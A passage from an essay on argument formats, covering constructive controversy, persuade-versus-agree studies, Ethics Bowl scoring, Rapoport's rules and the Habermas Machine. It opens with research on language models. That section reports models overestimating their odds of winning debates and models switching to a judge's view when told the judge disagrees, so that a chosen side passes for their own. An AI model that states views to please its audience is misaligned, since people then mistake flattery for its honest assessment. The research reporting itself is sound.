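Lehr and colleagues saw the effect of choice as analogous to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that is supposed to make people adjust their attitudes to match what they have freely done. They also discussed a simpler explanation, that a model continues in the tone of the text already in the conversation. A commentary by Cummins and colleagues, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, favours this kind of explanation, noting that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change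 answers drastically. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr (2025) denied having claimed that the model is sentient and offered new data. The evidence for cognitive dissonance in humans is also uncertain. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, a group of laboratories repeated a 1983 experiment in which students wrote essays supporting a campus alcohol ban, and the results cast doubt on the theory.

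On either account, someone who wants a model's unprompted view of a question should not ask for it in the conversation where the model has just argued one side.

An opponent's arguments can also shift a model's position. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models argue opposite sides of moral dilemmas and of questions about whether to grant a risky request, then compared each model's stated position before and after. GPT-5's position shifted in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1's in 44.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. These shifts are away from the model's starting position, the reverse of self-persuasion. They may reflect open-mindedness or pliability, and moral dilemmas have no answer key to tell the two apart.

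Changing position does not stop models from overestimating their chances of winning. In an experiment with 60 three-round policy debates, ten language models privately estimated their probability of winning. Their average estimate was 72.9% at the start and 83% by the final round. Because only one side can win, the two estimates in a debate should total about 100%, but these averages imply totals of 146% and 166%. In 61.7% of the debates, both models put their own chances at 75% or more. The human confidence gap of 5.9 points corresponds to a total of about 106%. The comparison is rough because the human debaters estimated the strength of their side in other rooms, while the models predicted their own victory.

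More recent work suggests that the problem also occurs in discussions without a winner. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tracked models' confidence as they discussed a question in groups. Confidence rose by 5.5 points in groups that reached the right answer and by 10.5 points in groups that reached a wrong one. Even the groups that were wrong finished close to 90% confident.

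Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, examined whether it matters which side a model would have chosen for itself. They asked four models 300 moral and other contentious questions, five times each and then in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides of each question, with a weaker model as judge.

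All four models were more persuasive when defending the answer they had originally given. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge tended to favour the same position on a question whichever models were debating it. If the judge and the debaters usually leaned the same way, as models trained on similar text might, then a debater arguing its own belief would often be arguing the side the judge already preferred. This problem affects the human tournaments less, because sides were assigned at random and the analysis compared speakers on the same motion.

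A separate test gave a contrasting result. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, without being told which one matched the model's original answer. It tended to rate the arguments against that answer as clearer and more relevant, and they also cited more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more elaborate work, as it does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison holds. A simpler possibility is that the less natural side of a question needs more support. Either way, an argument that cites a lot of evidence doesn't show that the model would give the same answer when it has no side to defend.

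The models also changed sides to suit an audience. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues let a model choose its position after it read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with its original answer. The models often switched to the judge's view, but they rarely abandoned their own when they had no such description. People can easily mistake a side chosen to please the judge for the model's real view, which they would not do if the side were openly assigned.

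## Classroom controversy with switched sides and a joint summary

David and Roger Johnson, two education professors at the University of Minnesota, developed a classroom format called constructive controversy, or structured academic controversy. Students begin on assigned sides, as debaters do, but switch sides partway through. At the end, the two sides try to reach agreement, which tournament debaters never have to do, and write one report together.

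Johnson and Johnson's *Academic Controversy* contrasts the method with debate, in which students defend a single position before a judge, and with "concurrence seeking", in which students hold back disagreement and settle quickly on a compromise. The method is supposed to keep students arguing without having them compete to win.

### One question through every step

*Constructive Controversy* (Johnson, Johnson and Smith, 2000) gives the example of an American history course in which students debate whether civil disobedience in a democracy is constructive or destructive. The teacher divides the class into groups of four and each group into two pairs, then gives each pair one answer to defend. Everyone reads background texts, including Thoreau's *Civil Disobedience* and Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail*. In a hypothetical group, Maya and Tom have to defend civil disobedience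 while Aisha and Leo attack it.

The pairs start by preparing the best case they can. Maya and Tom might argue that the sit-ins at segregated lunch counters forced the country to face an injustice that legislatures had tolerated for decades. This one-sided preparation ensures that the position gets a full hearing even if nobody in the group holds it. The tournament results suggest that students also start to persuade themselves at this stage.

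Each pair then presents its case while the other takes notes and asks about anything unclear. Aisha and Leo point out that Southern officials who defied court orders to desegregate schools could also claim to be following their consciences. In a policy debate, Maya would listen to this mainly for weaknesses, but here she has to understand it because she will soon argue it herself and later take an individual test on both positions.

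In the open discussion that follows, students ask for evidence, attack each other's reasoning and defend their own. Leo might ask how Maya knows that the sit-ins ended segregation, when there were also lawsuits and new federal laws. She would struggle to show that the sit-ins did it alone, so she has a reason to make the weaker claim that they hastened its end. This step mostly helps with calibration. It doesn't require students to admit anything, and they are still instructed to argue forcefully for their own side.

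Next the pairs switch sides. Maya and Tom present the strongest case that civil disobedience is destructive, and they may add new facts. The switch tests whether each pair has listened, and the opposing pair is best placed to object. Aisha, for example, will notice at once if Maya and Tom leave out the school officials. Switching should also offset the lopsided search for arguments at tournaments, where debaters prepared only one side of each motion. But when Maya says that civil disobedience breeds contempt for the law, everybody knows she is playing a part again and hasn't conceded the point.

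In the last step, students finally drop their assigned sides and say what they think. They have to find a synthesis that all four accept and write it up with the supporting evidence. The group might conclude that civil disobedience did good when protesters broke the law openly and accepted the penalty, a condition King set in his letter, and that it is dangerous when officials use it to escape the courts. To reach that conclusion, Maya has to grant the point about officials and Leo has to grant that the sit-ins achieved something, but neither loses by conceding because there is no judge or winner.

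The whole procedure fits into a long lesson. In *Applying constructive controversy*, Vollmer, Gockel and Manser (2025) ran it with university students in 85 minutes. They added a second round of discussion and had the pairs physically change places before switching sides. The students spent only ten of those minutes on finding a consensus.

### The joint report as a neutral summary

Students have to set out the best evidence and reasoning from both positions in the joint report, so it should contain a neutral summary that both sides accept as fair. Leo can object to any sentence that misstates his case, whereas opponents in a university debate can't veto what the closing speaker says. He has also just spent an hour arguing both sides of the question, which most judges have not done.

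But the report also has to end in a joint position. Suppose Leo accepts every sentence about the evidence and still thinks that civil disobedience does more harm than good. If he signs the conclusion anyway, he is publicly asserting something he doesn't believe, and readers can't tell. The group would be more honest if it agreed on the summary and recorded that one of the four rejected the conclusion.

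SERC's *What is Structured Academic Controversy?* (2008), a guide for teachers, recommends the method partly because it avoids marginalising students whose beliefs differ from the majority's. It also expects students to reach a consensus, which puts the most pressure on those students.

How much pressure they feel probably depends on what the teacher rewards. If marks depend on how well the report handles the evidence, Maya has a reason to mention a weakness, because concealing it would make the group's work worse. If the teacher mainly wants to see four people agree, the group does better by leaving awkward points out.

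### What the inventors measured

Johnson and Johnson's main experimental comparison with debate dates from 1985. Johnson and colleagues assigned 72 sixth-graders (usually aged 11 or 12) to three conditions, balanced for sex, reading ability and disability. All the children studied a controversial issue using materials for both sides. In the controversy condition, each group split into a pair for and a pair against. In the debate condition, each child represented a position in a debate with the other three group members. The remaining children studied alone.

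Children in the controversy groups exchanged the most material, searched hardest for more information, and re-evaluated their positions and changed their attitudes the most. They also liked the subject best and had the highest self-esteem, and children with and without disabilities were most accepting of one another in these groups. Debate did better than individual study on the same measures.

Re-evaluating one's position is the measure closest to candour, but a child can change her mind because the evidence is good or because the other three in her group want to finish the report. The effective sample was also smaller than the number of children, since children who argue with one another don't provide independent results. If the conditions were equal in size, each had 24 children, or about six groups of four.

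Johnson and colleagues pooled the available studies in a 2000 article. The figures below are controversy's lead over debate, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Average advantage over debate | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement and quality of decisions | 0.40 | 6 |
| Cognitive reasoning | 1.35 | 1 |
| Perspective-taking | 0.22 | 2 |
| Motivation | 0.45 | 5 |
| Attitudes | 0.81 | 1 |
| Liking for one another | 0.72 | 6 |
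| Social support | 0.92 | 6 |
| Self-esteem | 0.51 | 2 |

An advantage of 0.40 would move an average student from a debate class to about the 66th percentile of that class, a large gain for a change in lesson plan. But the six results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Treating them as independent and weighting them equally gives a rough 95% interval for the average from just below zero to about 0.85. The very large figure for reasoning comes from a single comparison.

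Controversy's advantage over debate was smallest for perspective-taking (0.22), where switching sides ought to help most. That figure comes from two results with a standard deviation of 0.42, so if it is their simple average, one of them must have slightly favoured debate. Among outcomes with at least five comparisons, controversy had its biggest leads in how much students liked and supported one another. That is a good reason for a teacher to use it, but it doesn't show that students argued honestly. None of the eight outcomes measures whether they admitted points that damaged their case or stated their confidence accurately.

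The Johnsons again concluded in a later meta-analysis, *Energizing Learning* (2009), that intellectual conflict can benefit both learning and well-being. However, combining more studies cannot remove a bias they share. The inventors ran much of this research themselves, often on a small scale. Smith, Johnson and Johnson tested 84 sixth-graders in three conditions in *Can conflict be constructive*, and had 36 engineering students argue about hazardous waste and about coal versus nuclear power in *Effects of controversy on learning in cooperative groups*. People who have spent decades developing a method may teach it more enthusiastically than the alternative, even if they collect the data scrupulously.

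### Newer trials by other researchers

*When Instructions Based on Constructive Controversy Boost Synergy in Online Groups* reports a more recent experiment that measured group performance, a more objective outcome than attitudes. In it, 125 people completed a decision-making task alone and were then randomly assigned to video meetings, where some groups discussed the task freely and others followed instructions based on constructive controversy. The instructed groups were more likely to outperform their own best member. To do that, members have to combine what they know or correct one another's mistakes, not just defer to whoever knows most.

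The benefit may not last after the guidance ends. Michinov and colleagues gave groups similar guidance during a training task, then had them do a second task. The guidance improved group performance only on the training task, although participants who had received it reported better social skills and communication on the second. This suggests that the guidance helps while it is in place, but gives less reason to think that people acquire a lasting habit.

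Vollmer and colleagues studied the full procedure, including the switch of sides, but without a comparison group. In 29 teams, 116 students argued over whether a company should trust employees to manage their own hours or install time clocks. Students in teams that rated their discussion as more constructive also reported learning more. Vollmer and colleagues call this a positive effect of constructive controversy, but that claim is too strong. Both ratings came from questionnaires completed after the same discussion, and a student who enjoyed it could easily rate both the discussion and their learning highly.

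Vollmer and colleagues also found that the link between a constructive discussion and reported learning was stronger among people who usually avoid open disagreement. They suggest that these people can't stay silent when a procedure makes everyone argue. If so, the procedure could bring out objections that would go unspoken in a free discussion, though a questionnaire about learning can't confirm that it did.

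### Telling pairs to persuade or to agree

Controversy and debate differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which rule matters. Mark Felton, Merce Garcia-Mila and their colleagues therefore kept the topic and the partners' disagreement constant and changed the goal.

*Deliberation versus Dispute* (Felton, Garcia-Mila and Gilabert, 2009) studied 101 twelve-year-olds at a school near Tarragona, Spain. Over eight science lessons, they considered three dilemmas about energy, such as whether the city should build a nuclear plant. The researchers paired children who already disagreed, so nobody had an assigned side. The pairs argued for 15 minutes on each dilemma, some to convince their partners and others to reach a consensus. A third group worked alone, listing the advantages and disadvantages of each option. Afterwards, all the children took a knowledge test and wrote an energy plan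 for the region, with instructions to discuss the pros and cons of each energy source.

| Result afterwards | Told to persuade (31) | Told to agree (34) | Worked alone (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test, out of 10 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Quality of argument in the plan, out of 10 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Plans that considered limits of the writer's own view | 12 (39%) | 22 (65%) | 10 (29%) |
| Plans that contained a counterclaim | 2 (6%) | 5 (15%) | 1 (3%) |

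The third row comes closer to measuring candour than anything in the Johnsons' table. Each child was writing alone, with no partner to placate, and those who had sought agreement were much more willing to mention flaws in their own proposal. The last row is less encouraging, because even children who had sought agreement seldom mentioned any advantages of the options they had rejected, although the instructions asked them to. The gap between the two talking groups on the knowledge test could be due to chance.

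Felton and colleagues also counted bare assertions in the conversations, such as "I'm right and that's all". Children told to persuade averaged 4.5 of these, compared with 2.1 among those told to agree. In one persuading pair, Norbert backed nuclear power and Xavier backed fossil fuels. They argued about radioactive leaks and acid rain until each announced that he would not change his opinion.

But the instructions had told them not to. Children in the persuading condition read that "you must maintain your position until the end". The other prompt gave extra help by telling children to identify their differences and analyse the reasons for them before moving closer. The experiment therefore compares two packages of rules. It provides more evidence about formats with assigned sides, which also forbid a speaker to give up the position, than about what happens when people merely want to convince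 each other, on which it provides little.

The result on limitations also needs some caution, because Felton and colleagues tested eight features of the plans separately. If the goal had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 3.6% of the time, which would be weak evidence if it were the only such result among the eight. But four of the eight features favoured the agreement group at the usual 5% level, so the general pattern is more secure than any single result.

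### Coding concessions and one-sided arguments

*The effect of argumentative task goal on the quality of argumentative discourse* (Garcia-Milà, Gilabert and colleagues, 2013) analysed conversations about energy with a scheme based on that of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided an argument into parts such as a claim, the data behind it and a rebuttal, which gives the circumstances in which the claim would fail. "Wind farms are the best choice because they emit no carbon dioxide, unless the region has too little wind" contains all three. Pupils seeking agreement scored higher on five of the six argument structures that included a rebuttal. The groups again numbered 31 and 34, so these were probably the same children as in the 2009 study.

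Felton and Crowell (2022), in *Argumentation as a Collaborative Enterprise*, used a finer scheme with 45 codes for individual moves. Four of the codes distinguish ways of conceding. The examples here are from an imaginary supporter of the death penalty.

| Code | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | Agrees with a reason the partner gave | "Yes, courts have convicted innocent people." |
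| Accommodate | Adjusts an argument to fit the partner's point, keeping the same position | "Then it may deter planned murders, but not impulsive ones." |
| Position-qualification | Limits a claim or the position itself | "I would keep it only where guilt is beyond question." |
| Withdraw | Takes back an earlier point | "I was wrong to say it costs less than prison." |

The scheme also distinguishes disagreement that criticises the partner's last claim from disagreement that responds with an unrelated claim. A speaker who keeps changing the subject may seem to have many arguments without ever addressing an objection.

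Felton and Crowell applied the codes to online chats between 157 pairs who disagreed about capital punishment. About half the pairs were first-year college students, and the others were law students or doctoral students in science. The researchers randomly assigned each pair to persuade or to seek consensus. At both levels of experience, people seeking consensus spent more of the conversation reviewing what they had established and qualifying or accepting positions. This is partly because they were following instructions, since people told to agree should make more moves that coders classify as agreeing.

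The goal had another effect, but only on the first-year students. Those told to persuade made new claims more often than any other group, frequently instead of answering their partners. The law and science students asked more questions and paraphrased their partners more, whichever goal they had. Even when trying to persuade, one of them adjusted her argument twice after her partner made good points. Experience may therefore encourage some of the same habits that the agreement rule encourages in beginners, though people who choose law or science may have argued this way before they enrolled.

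Felton and Crowell left withdrawals out of the statistical comparison because they were too unevenly distributed across conversations, so the comparison omits the clearest admission of error among the moves they coded. Like Hamblin's commitment stores, the codes also can't show whether a speaker believes what she concedes, and a person told to agree has a motive to concede things she doesn't believe.

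What people write afterwards is a better check. Felton, Crowell and Liu (2015), in *Arguing to Agree*, asked participants to write essays supporting their own opinions on capital punishment. Those who had sought consensus were more likely to cite claims that challenged their position, to reconcile those claims with it, and to use points their partners had introduced. In Villarroel, Felton and Garcia-Mila (2016), *Arguing against confirmation bias*, young adults wrote about graphs that supported their view, challenged it or were ambiguous. Those who had argued to persuade were more likely to misinterpret the evidence than those who had argued to agree. Misinterpretation is more worrying than a one-sided essay, because a writer who leaves out a contrary graph may still know what it shows, while one who misreads it can sincerely mislead others.

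These papers provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because some reuse conversations from earlier studies. *Arguing collaboratively* (Felton, Garcia-Mila and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed conversations from an earlier study. *The role of argumentative discourse goals in mitigating my-side bias* (Felton and Crowell, 2017) reused conversations from a recent essay experiment, and the first-year chats in the 2022 paper probably come from the same source.

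Results from other samples are more mixed. In *Effect of argumentative goals in the quality of argumentative dialogue*, the writing of 40 pairs of trainee teachers improved after either kind of conversation, but bias fell and counterarguments increased in the group that sought consensus. *Persuasion versus deliberation*, a study of 168 Chinese fourth-graders, reports different advantages for each goal.

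### Three years of practice

Deanna Kuhn and Amanda Crowell (2011) tested a much longer programme in *Dialogic Argumentation as a Vehicle for Developing Young Adolescents' Thinking*. For three years, middle-school pupils took a regular class in which they argued about social issues by computer chat. Two pupils who shared a view worked together against one opposing pair after another, and could reread the exchange on the screen. Pupils in a comparison class discussed issues with their teacher and wrote more essays.

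In essays on a topic new to both classes, pupils from the programme were more likely to address the opposing side as well as their own. They also showed more awareness of what evidence would bear on the question. The comparison pupils had more practice at writing essays, so a lack of practice can't explain their weaker performance.

These pupils argued for their own opinions against real opponents, and each topic led up to a contest between the two sides. They did not have to write a joint report. The programme therefore counts against the idea that only a search for agreement makes people consider both sides, and it fits the finding that the goal mattered less to law and science students. An essay that covers the opposing case may still show more skill than candour, because a good advocate anticipates objections.

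### Agreeing too soon

An opinion piece in Education Week (2017) warns that teachers sometimes push students into premature agreement to avoid conflict. The Johnsons share this worry, which is why they treat concurrence-seeking as a rival to their method. In their 2000 figures, controversy beat concurrence-seeking by 0.68 standard deviations on achievement, across 15 comparisons, and by 0.91 on perspective-taking, across nine. Controversy's advantage on perspective-taking is about four times as large over concurrence-seeking as over debate. If these numbers are roughly right, students who agree too readily may understand the other side less well than students who debate competitively.

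One of Felton and colleagues' examples shows how an objection can go unanswered. Aaron favoured a fossil fuel plant and Paul a nuclear one, and they settled on wind farms. Paul had objected that turbines consume energy when there is no wind, and that clearing land for them destroys habitats. Aaron answered the objection about habitats by suggesting windy places without trees. In the published part of the conversation, neither boy returns to the objection about windless periods, although it is the more serious problem for a city's power supply. Felton and colleagues present the pair as a model of collaboration, and in most ways they are.

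Experiments on adults partly support the objection. According to Felton and Crowell, a 2010 study of undergraduates by Asterhan, Butler and Schwarz found that people trying to persuade belittled their partners' contributions more, but also reasoned more critically. Asterhan (2013), in *Epistemic and interpersonal dimensions of peer argumentation*, adds that challenges and rebuttals are better predictors than supportive explanation of how much individuals learn about difficult concepts.

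Thiebach, Mayweg-Paus and Jucks (2016), in *Better to agree or disagree*, told pairs discussing scientific information to focus on either the differences or the similarities between their views. Focusing on differences improved both the discussion and individual critical thinking, while focusing on similarities made people more motivated to work together. A teacher who judges the exercises by how motivated students seem could therefore choose the one that does less for their critical thinking.

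The same problem affects a 2021 study of American high-school students by Paula McAvoy and colleagues. Students found discussions aimed at consensus more comfortable than debates, according to *Political discussions focused on consensus more comfortable, less divisive for students* (2021). The sample was politically varied but whiter, wealthier and more conservative than young Americans in general, according to UNCG (2021). Comfort might help a shy student admit a doubt, but it might equally mean that nobody raised an objection that would have prevented agreement.

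I think the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The Spanish children who did well were told to agree, but only after working out where they differed and why, which is close to what Thiebach and colleagues found useful. Asking for agreement is risky when agreeing is the quickest way to finish. A teacher could reduce this risk by asking each group to list the objections it had not answered, and by accepting a report in which the four students still disagree.

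Another option is to drop the demand for agreement. In *Dialogue vs. Debate*, Wald, Apalkova and colleagues (2021) told some people who disagreed to try to understand each other's opinions and others to try to convince each other. Those who were told to understand each other shared more information and reached better decisions.

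## Ethics Bowl and other formats that reward fair restatement

Ethics Bowl is a competition in which teams discuss moral dilemmas. Wald and colleagues could simply tell people to try to understand each other because nobody was competing, but Ethics Bowl students want to win, so the organisers try to encourage similar behaviour by awarding points for it. The philosopher Robert Ladenson ran the first one at the Illinois Institute of Technology in 1993. College teams now compete under the Association for Practical and Professional Ethics, and school teams under the National High School Ethics Bowl, based at the University of North Carolina.

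### A match without assigned sides

Teams study a set of cases for weeks before the match. A moderator then picks one case and asks a question about it that the teams have not seen. The 2018 high-school final, for example, included a case on whether states may stop people with felony convictions from voting.

The National High School Ethics Bowl's *Rules Manual* (2023) divides a match into two halves. In the first half, Team A presents its answer for five or six minutes, Team B comments for three, and Team A responds for three. Three judges then question Team A for ten minutes. In the second half, the teams swap roles and discuss a new case.

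Ethics Bowl teams do not have to argue for or against a position. College commentators "do not need to disagree" with the presenting team, according to the Association for Practical and Professional Ethics' *Guide to Scoring* (2026). High-school commentators are supposed to help the other team perfect its presentation, for example by pointing out contradictions and omissions. They may not use their time to present their own position, and a team that asks rapid questions to overwhelm its opponents, as policy debaters do with arguments, will score badly.

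Murphy's objection to defending views one does not hold mostly does not apply to Ethics Bowl. The National High School Ethics Bowl's *How Ethics Bowl Works* describes teams' views as entirely the students' own. But a team presents only one position, and its five students may not all believe it. The Association for Practical and Professional Ethics' *Intercollegiate Ethics Bowl History & Overview* (2025) asks teams to agree on positions they feel they "can explain and defend", which is a weaker requirement than belief. A student who lost the argument during practice may still have to present the majority's view, and a team can choose the answer it expects judges to like.

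### What the judges score

The high-school points below come from the National High School Ethics Bowl's *Match Scoring Criteria* (2025), and the college points come from the Association for Practical and Professional Ethics' *2025 IEB National FAQs* (2025). Each of the three judges fills in a separate score sheet.

| What a team does | High school | College |
|---|---|---|
| Presents its answer | 15 | 30 |
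| Comments on the other team's answer | 10 | 10 |
| Responds to the other team's comments | 10 | 10 |
| Answers the judges' questions | 20 | 10 |
| Keeps the dialogue respectful | 5 | Scored separately |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

At both levels, a third of the presentation score (5 points for school teams and 10 for college teams) depends on how well the team considers other viewpoints, especially those that would matter most to people who disagree with it. College judges expect a team to show that it appreciates the merits of opposing arguments and then to respond to those arguments.

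High-school teams can earn half of their points, and college teams a third, by responding to criticism from the other team or the judges.

The college organisers call their marks for respect Spirit Points. The 2025 national rules did not count these points towards the result, but regional organisers can. Under the Cincinnati Ethics Center's *Ohio River Valley Regional Rules* (2026), each judge can add up to five Spirit Points to a team's score, which raises the maximum for a match from 180 points to 195. A hostile team could finish 12 points behind an equally thoughtful but courteous one.

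A version for younger pupils comes closest to directly rewarding a concession. Under the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *2026 Middle School Ethics Bowl Information and Rules* (2026), a match in Indiana ends with each team saying which of the other team's points "really made you think". The answer is worth 5 of the 35 points each judge can award. A pupil can answer well without conceding anything, since a point may make her think without changing her mind. But she knows the question is coming, so she has a reason to listen for such a point.

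### One concession under two sets of rules

Suppose a team claims that extending Medicare to every American would leave nobody worse off. Its opponents point out that a healthy young worker with cheap private insurance would pay more in extra tax than she saved in premiums, and the team knows they are right.

| What the team does next | Ethics Bowl, response score out of 10 | Policy debate |
|---|---|---|
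| Admits the point and argues that the gain to the uninsured justifies the cost | Up to 10, if the judge finds the response insightful and complete | No credit for the admission itself. The other side can treat the cost as settled |
| Denies it with a weak argument | 3 or 4 | The denial may survive if the other side runs out of time to answer it |
| Ignores it | 1 or 2, if it was the main criticism | The other side can claim the point as conceded |

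Policy debaters sometimes admit a small drawback because admitting it leaves more time to argue that the benefits outweigh it. They do this when it helps them win, and the judge gives no separate score for being straightforward.

The Ethics Bowl score sheet has no line for concessions either, so any reward for conceding depends on the judge. The National High School Ethics Bowl acknowledges that some judges may see a change of position as a sign of poor preparation. It tells them that changing one's mind is "not necessarily negative" and asks them to consider whether the original and revised positions were each well thought out. This advice is sensible, but it means a team can still lose points for having needed to concede. High-school judges fill in their scores after the questioning, by which time they know that the claim "nobody worse off" was wrong and can mark the presentation down for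 it. College judges score each part as soon as it ends, which better protects a team that concedes late.

Ethics Bowl also still has a winner. A commenting team can earn 10 points for a helpful criticism, but that criticism may help its opponents earn 10 for their reply. A cynical team could overclaim on purpose so that it could back down gracefully, and no criterion directly rewards calibration.

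### Evidence on the students

For a long time, the evidence that Ethics Bowl changes people was mainly testimonials. A contributor to *Reflections on the Intercollegiate Ethics Bowl*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, recalled receiving probably hundreds of messages from participants over more than 25 years, nearly all containing praise. In *The virtues of Ethics Bowl*, Vazquez and Prinzing wrote that they knew of no systematic study of its impact on students.

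Vazquez and Prinzing began with a survey of 62 students at the 2022 national high-school championship. All of them said that Ethics Bowl improved their critical thinking, and 90% said that it changed their ethical and political beliefs, though mostly only a little or moderately. Nobody scored below the midpoint on a scale of intellectual humility, the readiness to recognise that one may be wrong. The scale asks people how well statements such as "I recognize the value in opinions that are different from my own" describe them. The researchers point out that speakers at the championship often praise humility, so students knew which answer sounded good.

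Another of their tests is harder to fake. Students read a list of people, places and ideas and marked the ones they had heard of, without knowing that some were invented. About two-thirds claimed to have heard of at least one invented item. This is the closest measure of calibration in the study, and it suggests that even finalists sometimes claim knowledge they lack. Without a comparison group, it can't show whether they do so less often than other teenagers.

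*Does Collaborative Dialogue Increase Intellectual Humility About Ethics and Politics?*, a later and much larger investigation, reports three main studies with 1,740 adolescents. The first two compared students in an extracurricular programme of collaborative dialogue with their peers over time. The programme was probably the high-school Ethics Bowl, a main focus of the adolescent humility project described in the Parr Center for Ethics' *Research Overview*. The third study randomly assigned students to almost an hour of collaborative dialogue or to a comparison condition. The researchers used self-reports, behaviour and analysis of students' writing, and the results consistently contradicted the idea that such dialogue increases humility.

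Students who learn to notice their own arrogance could rate themselves as less humble, which would affect the self-reports but is a poor explanation for the behavioural results. The findings don't show whether students concede more during a match, when judges reward them for it, but they suggest that whatever students do in matches doesn't become a general trait.

There is less evidence on college students. The Parr Center for Ethics' *Center Partners with APPE for New Ethics Bowl Study* (2023) announced the first study of the intercollegiate competition, with four surveys between October and December 2023 and a control group at each college. No results appear to be public. Vazquez and Prinzing also proposed comparing Ethics Bowl with debate, and recording matches so that trained observers could score how teams behave. Neither kind of study seems to have been published, so the central claim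 about the format, that its scoring makes students more candid than debate does, remains untested.

### Restating a case to its owner's satisfaction

Ethics Bowl judges decide whether a team has treated an opposing view fairly. An older rule leaves that decision to the person who holds the view. The psychologist Carl Rogers suggested in 1951 that people in an argument should make their own point only after restating what the previous speaker said, to that speaker's satisfaction. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, developed the idea in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), adding that one should look for the conditions under which the opponent's position would be valid.

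The philosopher Daniel Dennett condensed this into four steps, now known as Rapoport's rules, in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013). A critic must first restate the other person's position so well that they wish they had put it that way themselves. The critic then lists the points on which the two agree, particularly any that are not widely accepted, and mentions anything learned from the other person. Criticism is allowed only after these three steps.

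The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes long-term thinking, has required fair restatement in public debates, including one in 2008 about synthetic biology between the bioengineer Drew Endy and the campaigner Jim Thomas. One speaker presents a case, and the other must summarise it to the first speaker's satisfaction before arguing the opposite. Then they swap roles.

Suppose Nina opposes national health insurance because Congress would underfund it in lean years and patients would have no other insurer to turn to. Omar begins, "You think the government can't run anything." Nina rejects this. He tries again, "You think a single insurer is only as reliable as its budget, and that patients couldn't leave if the budget failed." She accepts. Omar has shown that he understands her argument, and Nina has agreed to a specific version of it. If he later shows that the budget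 could be protected by law, she can't easily reply that she meant something else. The accepted summary works much like an entry in Hamblin's commitment store.

Omar has admitted nothing, however, and may think the argument is terrible. Dennett's second and third steps call for admissions, but the Long Now rule requires only the restatement. It tests whether a speaker can understand an opposing case and is willing to present it without distortion, but not whether he believes his own.

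Both speakers can abuse the rule. Nina could keep rejecting good summaries to use up Omar's time, or use her corrections to give her speech again. Omar could repeat her sentences without understanding them. A moderator can deal with most of this by limiting the number of attempts and requiring Omar to use his own words.

A harder problem arises when both speakers are polite. Suppose Nina also claimed, without evidence, that waiting times would double. Omar leaves this out of his summary because it seems unfair to dwell on her weakest point, and she gladly accepts the improved version. The audience hears a better argument but doesn't learn that she overclaimed. Nina might have been less happy with an accurate summary, so her approval doesn't show that Omar's was accurate.

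In the "ideological Turing test", which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011, the opponent can't veto a restatement. Omar would answer questions as if he opposed national insurance, and readers would try to tell his answers from those of people who really oppose it. Passing still wouldn't show what he thinks of the arguments, and a good mimic might pass by copying the usual phrases.

### A machine that drafts the common ground

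Students who write a joint report control its wording, but someone outside the dispute can write the summary instead so that neither side does. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) gave this job to a language model. They named the system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people can reach agreement by exchanging reasons under fair conditions.

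Suppose a group of five is considering whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately writes an opinion. The system drafts many group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the most promising drafts, which the members then rate and rank. Next, each member writes a critique of the winning statement. The system uses the opinions and critiques to draft revised statements, and the group chooses again.

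The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with a human mediator, Tessler and colleagues randomly picked one participant in each group to write statements for the others. Group members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. People also rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased.

The preference was real but modest, since two equally good mediators would each win half the time. It also shows only that the system did better than an ordinary member of the public given the task. A trained mediator who could ask people what they meant would be harder to beat.

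Groups were less divided after using the system, while people who only read one another's opinions did not converge in the same way. The Guardian reported an average rise in agreement of about eight percentage points. On an evenly split question, this is equivalent to four people in every hundred changing sides, which turns a 50–50 split into 54–46, a gap of eight points. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were chosen to resemble the British population.

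Less division is not necessarily an improvement, and the questions had no answer key, so the experiments can't show whether people moved towards better-supported views. The result does seem to involve more than a minority giving in, since Tessler and colleagues reported that the system's statements gave dissenting voices a prominent place instead of simply appealing to the majority. To measure how closely the statements matched each camp's opinions, they used text embeddings, which represent passages as numbers so that a computer can compare their meaning.

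### What the critics add

People using the Habermas Machine write to the system and never talk to each other, which is the main concern of *Computation and Deliberation*, an article in Communications of the ACM. It accepts that the findings are statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. The health-insurance example gives a practical reason to agree. Omar learned what Nina meant because she could reject his first summary to his face and he had to try again. Someone who only reads a polished group statement doesn't have to summarize another person's view and revise the summary when that person objects.

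Tessler and colleagues warned that participants need to contribute in good faith, because the system does not check whether written opinions are sincere or factually accurate. Someone who mildly opposes letting 16-year-olds vote could claim to be outraged to try to pull the statement further towards his view. A confident falsehood could also end up in the statement if nobody in the group recognises it as false.

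*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, notes that there has been much speculation about language models in deliberation but relatively little empirical work on how well they perform. The case for machine mediation therefore still depends heavily on the 2024 experiments.

### Fair summaries and acceptable ones

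Tessler and colleagues trained the system to produce statements with "the goal of maximizing group approval ratings", which raises a further problem. A statement can be acceptable to the group without being a fair summary, which has to tell a reader what each side thinks, why, and where they still disagree.

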